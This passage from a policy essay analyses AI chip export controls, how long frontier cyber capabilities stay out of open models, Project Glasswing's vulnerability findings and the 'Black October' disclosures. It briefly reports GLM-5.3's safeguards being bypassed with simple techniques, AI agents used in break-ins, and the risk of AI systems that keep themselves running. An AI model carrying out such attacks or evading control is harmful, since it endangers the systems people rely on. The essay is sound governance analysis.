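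Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the new policy's conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

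In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Each company still had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

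In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, but did not say why. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Intermediaries may have bought some of the others, or the 600,000 may include chips nobody has paid for.

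For most of 2026, then, Beijing did at least as much as Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres. If Chinese developers were short of chips that year, part of the shortage was their own government's choice, and American controls did not cause all of the resulting delay.

Meanwhile, many Chinese companies could use better chips than the H200 by renting them. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company based in China. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes advice BIS had given that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into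 Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

BIS tried to close this route with the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains the reasoning.

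The Blackwell fingerprints would look the same whether DeepSeek or Moonshot used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia. Smuggling would point to weak enforcement, while renting would mean that the rules, as companies then understood them, let Chinese developers use the best chips. Either way, these models don't show what Chinese developers can do when they are confined to older hardware.

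Z.ai might be a better test. The newest of its models that DePue could read matched Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Yet Z.ai produced GLM-5.3, so a developer without detectable access to Blackwell could still get close to the frontier, at least in hacking. The match doesn't show whether Z.ai obeyed the rules, because the Hopper generation includes both the banned H100 and the H800, which was legal until late 2023. It does seem to conflict with Brookings' statement that GLM-5 relied entirely on Chinese chips, unless DePue read a different GLM model or Z.ai changed hardware after creating the starting numbers.

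Delays in the rules also make their effect harder to judge. Reports of a planned ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run large models quickly, appeared in July 2024, but the ban didn't come until December. Lin and Heim think China probably stockpiled enough in those months to supply its own chipmakers for a while. They also say the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip components for Huawei before the United States tightened its checks. A rule announced in one year may therefore not affect Chinese models until a year or two later, after Washington has changed it.

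Congress may soon make the controls stricter and more stable. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed at this stage.

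- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them, such as location checks or audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gave the government a year to impose this. It also called for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so smugglers could move chips back before the auditors arrived.
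- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to do the same, which matters most for how fast Huawei can expand.

If all three pass and the remote-access rule survives, Chinese developers will for the first time face simultaneous limits on buying, renting and making advanced chips. The effect on their models would probably not be visible before 2028, because they could keep using the chips they already have. If the gap had widened well beyond seven months by then, that would be much better evidence that the controls work than anything available now, unless Beijing had caused the shortage itself by refusing foreign chips.

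## What is a delay of months or a few years worth?

A delay is worth whatever defenders get done before it ends. In 2026, they had about five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open model. Some large software companies fixed hundreds of flaws in that time, but the people who maintain the internet's shared code recorded few fixes. Five months is also too short for most defences against biological threats.

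### Time to prepare

AI policy researcher Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that governments should aim to gain time to prepare. It replies to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorists with such models could cause a catastrophe. But because a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, she thinks trying to withhold it indefinitely would require more invasive controls every year and still fail. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces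 of uranium.

She calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". People know then what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos Preview's equal, the buffer lasted 143 days, until the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If it doesn't, the buffer for long, complicated attacks had not ended by the autumn.

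The buffer can start before any model has the capability, because Toner counts from when people can clearly see the capability coming. Forecasting it earlier would therefore lengthen the buffer, as would slowing its spread, but chip controls can only slow the spread. Toner considers them useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many developers can build a frontier model. That limit could still help against the person in the basement, who is probably waiting for one of those developers to publish its model's weights.

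A delay gives society time to adapt, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For a hospital facing hackers who lock files for ransom, the threat of prosecution might deter an attack, patched software might block it, and good backups would help the hospital recover.

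Before a flaw is patched, somebody has to find it, confirm it and tell the software's maintainers, who have to write a fix that users then have to install. Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch exists, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. If those three months start when a fix comes out, a slow case takes about six months in all. A flaw that Mythos Preview found on its first day could then still have been unpatched on many computers when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

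### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing first gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, ten times as many as it had found in an older version with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

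Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Help Net Security reported that by late May, Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed more than 90 per cent. Anthropic said that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by finding them.

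*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws by 8 October and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. If it did all that reviewing after April, it reviewed roughly 1,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even with no new candidates.

Anthropic publishes a running count of these findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared two versions of the count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

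| Anthropic's count | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

By the September count, 11 days after the likely release of GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had fixed under 1 per cent of the findings.

That percentage makes the project look worse than it was. Nobody had confirmed most of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. By Poireault's figures, maintainers had been told about 5,083 of the publicly listed flaws by November and had fixed about 4 per cent of those. The count also seems to leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products, since its May total exactly matched the 23,019 from the open-source scan. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than the whole list showed as fixed. Garrity himself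 traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number that Anthropic listed as fixed.

Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few. After Anthropic's May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

False reports add to the problem because they take as much work to check as real ones. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of its findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. This is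 only one project, but it suggests that Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers without eliminating it.

Large companies have staff to fix flaws, so an extra month is worth a great deal to Microsoft or Mozilla. Microsoft's October update, its biggest ever, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. But maintainers on Anthropic's open-source list recorded about 40 fixes a month during the buffer, so three more months at that rate would have added only about 120.

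This is why some critics think the effort has gone to the wrong place. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the AI industry are spending resources on restricting access while neglecting work that would make systems harder to attack. A column in Lawfare, a national security publication, doubted that holding back such models for 90 days would achieve much. Another Lawfare column, from June, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to secure their systems instead. By contrast, Mowshowitz considered the restricted release necessary and every alternative vastly worse in *Claude Mythos #2*. Restricting access and securing systems compete for money and attention, but restrictions also give people time to secure their systems.

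### Black October

GLM-5.3 was released with weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64 to 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques. Less than eight weeks after the weights came out, so many serious flaws became public within a few days that security experts named the month "Black October".

Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that on 20 October the security teams of the major web browsers received an email containing eight private keys, the secret numbers that protect communications online. An Indian company, eMudhra, had issued them. Secure keys should be 116 digits long, but these had no more than three, and one was the number 4. The next day, two flaws emerged in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications. They could let an attacker take control of a machine. By 22 October, GitLab, a tool for software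 developers, had announced a patch for a flaw with the maximum severity score of ten, and Oracle had fixed one in its Java language that scored 9.1.

PHP caused the most alarm. Its maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the patch so that website owners would be ready to install it, but the details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Governments advised owners to take their sites down, and several European government websites went offline. In *Black October*, Sundararajan reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first patch left out older versions of PHP.

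None of this shows that open-weight models caused harm. Two groups of defenders found the PHP flaws, one with OpenAI's closed models and the other with models that Google's security company Wiz had built for internal use. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made it work. The discovery is therefore partly a success for defenders with better models, although they handled the announcement badly.

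The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of harm. Center for AI Safety reports that Google's threat researchers found the monthly rate had doubled during the year because of AI. But Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in published vulnerabilities doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. A disclosure may even reduce harm, because somebody can now fix the flaw. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it had traced to Anthropic. The millions of attempts against PHP don't show how many succeeded either.

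There were real attacks as well. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, cites a Reuters report of 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Security experts attributed a wave of attacks on companies in Japan and South Korea partly to AI. Some people also suspected AI in an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but nobody had confirmed it.

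There seems to be no public evidence that GLM-5.3 was behind any of these attacks. The criminals could have used an older open model or a closed one. Some of the incidents people grouped under Black October began before GLM-5.3 existed. For example, attackers tampered with the update servers of one backup program between April and July.

Industry leaders were more pessimistic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought it would be possible to fix every bug, and Anthropic's deputy head of information security said there wouldn't be time to patch critical infrastructure (UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), citing The Guardian). Their companies sell AI tools to defenders, so they have a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the backlog of unfixed open-source flaws supports their claims.

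### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the danger had been exaggerated. If Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, he wrote, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought existing risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. As evidence he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same threshold. More than a month after its release, there was little public sign that much had changed.

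On 30 October, after the PHP flaws, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He quotes the warnings he had in mind, from the podcast host Rob Wiblin and from Anthropic. Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thinks Mowshowitz was closer to the truth in predicting that attackers would get a huge supply of unknown flaws and that "it would be chaos". He says the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

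He largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He decided that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI's Firefox exploit works only if the attacker can get a victim to visit a particular website.

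We can't infer from a quiet September what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla, Microsoft and the other partners had been fixing their products for months. If Mythos Preview had leaked on its first day, attackers would have had it before any of those fixes, along with whatever advantage it still has over GLM-5.3 in long attacks. The quiet could therefore mean either that the threat was exaggerated or that the buffer gave defenders enough time.

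The small number of recorded open-source fixes is some evidence against the second explanation. If thousands of serious flaws were still open in September and criminals had a model that could find them, one might expect more damage. But criminals need time to adopt a new tool, victims often discover a break-in late, and many never report it. Five or six weeks was probably too short to judge. The evidence available by the end of October fits Lambert's description of an acceleration better than "disaster", though nobody has tested his claim about April.

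### When does a better model help the defender?

Defenders benefit from a lead when their model can find the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find, and when defenders can fix those flaws first. Once a company has written a patch, it can send copies to every customer at almost no cost. Browsers deliver patches well because they update themselves.

A delay protects a program much better if defenders use it to fix nearly all of the program's serious flaws. Suppose a newly published model gives an attacker a 5 per cent chance of finding and exploiting each of 100 serious flaws in a program. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of exploiting at least one. Fixing half the flaws lowers that only to 92 per cent. Fixing 90 lowers it to 40 per cent, and fixing 99 lowers it to 5 per cent. If the delay is short, defenders may do better to fix all the serious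 flaws in the most important programs than half the flaws in every program.

Releasing a fix also gives attackers a clue, as it did in Epoch AI's Firefox tests. In the PHP case, somebody accidentally released a video of the attack, others used AI to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a security company published its own fix six hours early. A lead of several months in finding flaws then became a race lasting hours.

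Some systems are not fixed in time because nobody can update them centrally. After the eMudhra discovery, browsers could reject the weak keys quickly, but many Linux systems needed a software update, and users had to fix some Mac tools by hand. Toner worries that changing how power companies and other critical infrastructure providers handle security could be extremely difficult, so even a year's delay might be too short for them.

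Keeping the best models private also shuts out defenders who aren't on the access list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, in July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive said that systems that stop one attack like this could stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* considered that claim overstated.

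Anthropic hopes to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders" (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The most plausible way to get one is to remove whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one by one. On 22 October, Anthropic said it had checked over 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to test whether a program meets a stated requirement. No future model, however capable, can exploit a flaw that a proof has ruled out, but the proof covers only the requirements that somebody thought to state.

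A few extra months could matter for ordinary patches. Under the earlier delay formula, halving a developer's compute delays it by about three and a half months at the tenfold catch-up rate. If chip controls had halved the compute of every developer that might have published a comparable model, the buffer would have been about 250 days instead of 143. That would have left time for the slow six-month case, plus about ten weeks to find the flaws. But this works only if those developers are limited by compute, and Z.ai's rapid improvement through post-training suggests that they may not have been.

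A buffer can also end before anyone trains a bigger model. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about a period when several new dangers arrive at once. Each new frontier model starts another buffer, so if repairs take six months and each buffer lasts five months, unfinished work accumulates.

### Vaccines take longer than patches

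Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the dangers of open models, suggests that human misuse, including bioterrorism, is "more troubling" than an AI takeover. It also suggests that if closed models were safe and open ones weren't, the closed models' lead of about six months would leave time to warn people and plan. That lead is less reassuring if the plan requires setting up factories.

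Toner suggests vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly make more of them, stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and checks on people who order DNA. She offers these as examples and says she is not a biosecurity expert. AI could speed up some of this research, but somebody still has to test vaccines on people, fill vials and distribute masks. In the covid pandemic, even with enormous funding, it took nearly 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country, and most of the world waited longer for doses.

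By the earlier estimate, about 13 months separated Claude Opus 4 from an open model that was probably as capable in biology. Toner thinks this buffer began a little sooner, because OpenAI said in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Counting from then gives about 16 months. A government could probably have bought a lot of masks in that time. DNA screening has taken longer, since President Biden's executive order addressed it in October 2023 and the US government was still introducing new rules three years later.

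After a model's weights are released, defenders have more time to prepare for biological weapons than for hacking. A hacker can use a downloaded model the same day, but someone who wants a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. For a novice, that work could take much longer than the gap between closed and open models. A trained biologist would need less time, so the delay gives the least protection against the people who could probably make the best use of a good model.

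Defences against disease also last longer than a software patch, which fixes only one flaw. A stock of masks or a good detection system helps against many diseases, whether or not AI helped create them, so governments can start preparing before a model crosses a threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous biological capability falls tenfold a year, starting a year earlier would add as much preparation time as cutting every potential publisher's compute to a tenth.

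## What would it take to deny a capability for many years?

Denying a capability to everyone for many years would probably take a worldwide ban on large training runs, inspectors in nearly every AI data centre, and limits on AI research. Governments would have to put these measures in place before anyone published a model with the capability. Nobody has tried this, but a few researchers have worked out what it might involve.

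### Are chips like uranium?

One argument for long-term denial compares chips to the material in nuclear bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper Toner was answering, argues that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and most owners would need permission to pass chips on. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that worn-out chips had been destroyed. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could make the chip check its location and shut down if somebody had moved it to the wrong country.

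The comparison has merit, since enriched uranium and advanced chips are both physical objects that very few organisations can make. Chips may even be easier to control at the source. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that nuclear export rules cover, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Hendrycks and colleagues also aim only to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They think China might help, because it has no interest in arming terrorists either.

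As Toner's uranium comparison suggests, a bomb's material requirement stays fixed, while the computing needed for a given AI capability falls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the uranium requirement fell threefold a year, the slow estimate for AI training, it would drop from 25 kilograms to about 100 grams after five years. At the tenfold rate, it would drop to a quarter of a gram.

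Hendrycks and colleagues support their comparison with a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. That is a good reason to think that a rival with fewer chips will have a weaker best model, but it doesn't show how much compute it will take to reach today's capability in three years.

Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, and Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing its weights. They also point out that chips are harder for border officials to detect because they aren't radioactive. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs despite nuclear controls, even though the amount of material a bomb needs is fixed.

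The nuclear record may still be a useful guide to inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument that checking compliance with AI limits could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear limits, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

### A limit that has to keep falling

*The Closing Window* (Barnett) describes a regime that would let governments restrain AI development. The regime follows a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Barnett co-wrote the treaty, and everyone who worked on it is at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. The plan is therefore much stricter than anyone would likely propose against hackers alone, but it is a detailed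 attempt to say what it would take to keep an AI capability from everyone.

The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data. Smaller runs need no permission.
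- People may keep using models that already exist, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared data centre with continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, on the treaty's fairly optimistic assumptions about their speed.

Suppose, as before, that the first model with capability X takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 500 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The requirement would reach the limit after 2.7 years if it fell tenfold a year, or after 5.7 years if it fell threefold a year. After that, a run within the limit could produce X, so governments would have to lower the limit. They would also have to monitor smaller clusters, because fewer chips could do the training in the same time. The table starts when the requirement reaches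 10²⁴ and assumes that both limits fall in step with it.

| Years later | Training limit, 3× a year | Largest unmonitored cluster | Training limit, 10× a year | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 10²² | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 10²¹ | 0.016 |

At the tenfold rate, inspectors would have to start monitoring gaming computers within about two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

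Enforcement also gets harder each time the limit is lowered. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Lowering the limit might be just as hard politically, because the head of the treaty's technical body could do so alone for only 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. If the limit had to fall every year, either country could refuse each new reduction.

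New chips would be the easier ones to track. About 90 per cent of the most advanced processors come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Under the treaty, a factory that didn't allow monitoring would have to stop making AI chips. Barnett expects far more trouble with chips already sold, especially smuggled ones with no paperwork. States might also hide chips in military data centres, or refuse to let a rival's inspectors into those centres.

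A cheat could also spread one training run over many small clusters connected through the internet. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. A slow link can still carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger flow of data that joint training needs. Most of the checking methods they examined still needed years of development, though physical inspections could substitute for some of them.

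The regime would work best against companies and states that need thousands of chips. The small group from the earlier calculations could legally keep its server of eight H100s. It would lack X only because nobody else was training or publishing X and because research restrictions kept the computing requirement high. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret state project could defeat the regime.

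Scher and colleagues also acknowledge large drawbacks, including losing the benefits of better AI, ending the American lead, and risking that inspectors leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, but Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. That may be a good reply if superintelligence is the alternative, but it is a poor one if the aim is to keep people from using a model that can exploit a browser. Few governments would accept a regime like this for that purpose.

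### Restrictions on research

The limit can stay where it is only if training methods nearly stop improving. For X to stay beyond a run of 10²⁴ operations for ten years, the computing it requires could fall by at most 1.9-fold a year. For 20 years, the maximum is 1.36-fold a year, which is slower than any of the estimates given earlier. Barnett concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

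The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or that helps people evade inspection. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a new technique in the code would be evidence of illegal research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Governments would interview these people regularly and protect whistleblowers.

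The ban is also meant to prevent sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar invention could leave the limits far too high before anyone noticed.

A research ban would mostly stop professional researchers in countries that enforce it. Some might move elsewhere, and a state could run a classified programme. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, interviewing people would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but hope the ban could be narrow. That seems optimistic, because a better way to train a medical model may well work for any model.

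### What governments couldn't undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers these five almost impossible:

- continued improvement in training methods
- a new approach that needs much less compute, or that gets dangerous results from longer inference
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
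- the release of such a model
- the release of an AI system that can keep itself running without people

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm, greatly help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. His classification shows that chip controls alone can't provide lasting denial, because governments can't make researchers forget a better training method. Governments might still find hidden chips or close a new factory, which Barnett rates as difficult, and they can change their minds about inspections.

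If somebody did train a dangerous model, governments would also have to control inference. They could check chips for forbidden work, such as weapons research, or make sure the chips ran only approved models. But the treaty allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, and 16 H100s have enough memory to run even the largest open models. Governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters, which is why Barnett wants to stop the training first.

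It is already too late to deny cyber capabilities like those of GLM-5.3 in this way. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, because its drafters don't think those models are catastrophically dangerous. GLM-5.3 would fit on 16 H100s, and people could probably adapt it as well. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If training GLM-5.3 took 10²⁵ operations, as guessed earlier, 1 per cent of that is 10²³, which is the treaty's limit on further training. The treaty could therefore deny only capabilities that published models don't have and can't gain with modest extra work.

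### Would fewer chips mean fewer discoveries?

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so limiting chips might slow the fall in compute requirements without any ban on research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated this by studying 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

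Many of the innovations took very little computing to develop. The experiments for the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips from 2016, which a single H100 could repeat in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only short tests. Developing these may still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a large model over many chips, took almost no operations to develop, but its inventors tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

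Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped. About half of the experiments could still have been run under a cap set at either the compute that trained GPT-2 or eight H100s. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow progress in methods in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

Counting innovations gives each one equal weight, but some matter far more than others. The transformer would have been possible under both caps, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. Barnett's conclusion therefore looks stronger than the figure of one half suggests.

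However, he counted only the experiments in published papers. That excludes failed attempts, where Lin and Heim think a developer with more chips has its advantage. He also left out later tests at larger scale, the secret methods of closed developers, and all post-training, which produced most of the known improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. But researchers with fewer chips could find ways to use less computing power, which would make a cap less effective.

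Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. Such caps would affect the sanctioned company with 750 rented chips, but probably not Chinese developers that already use thousands.

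A worldwide cap could double every wait for X if it removed half of all progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The computing needed for X would then fall 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, and the small group would wait 8.6 years instead of 4.3. But the cap would have to apply to American laboratories too, because their discoveries eventually help everyone. A worldwide cap of eight H100s would also end the training of frontier models, a much larger consequence than slower discovery.

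A shortage of chips might also push researchers towards methods that need less compute, and those methods would help a small group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that controls will encourage such research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open question, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

### Keeping methods secret

Secrecy about methods would also lengthen the wait. For an actor that has to train its own model, slowing the fall in computing cost from the tenfold to the threefold rate would have as large an effect as the worldwide cap, and it wouldn't require anyone to inspect a data centre.

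But methods are harder to guard than chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher who visits an adversarial country and can't leave until officials learn what they want to know. Secrecy is therefore more likely to stop a small group without contacts than a state that can recruit experts or spy on them.

Strict secrecy would also have drawbacks. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing them out would weaken the companies and send the researchers' knowledge abroad. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside scientists to check whether a model is safe.

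The main objection is that every leading developer would have to keep its training methods secret. DeepSeek described V3's training in such detail that Barnett could trace the innovations in it. Secrecy would also be hard to reconcile with the treaty, under which American and Chinese inspectors would read each other's training code. Scher and colleagues propose stopping inspectors from taking data away, but an inspector might remember a good idea just as a researcher would.

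### Who may use the model?

A developer can control access to its own model no matter how little compute training requires, but someone else may train a similar one. Other developers at least partly did so after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

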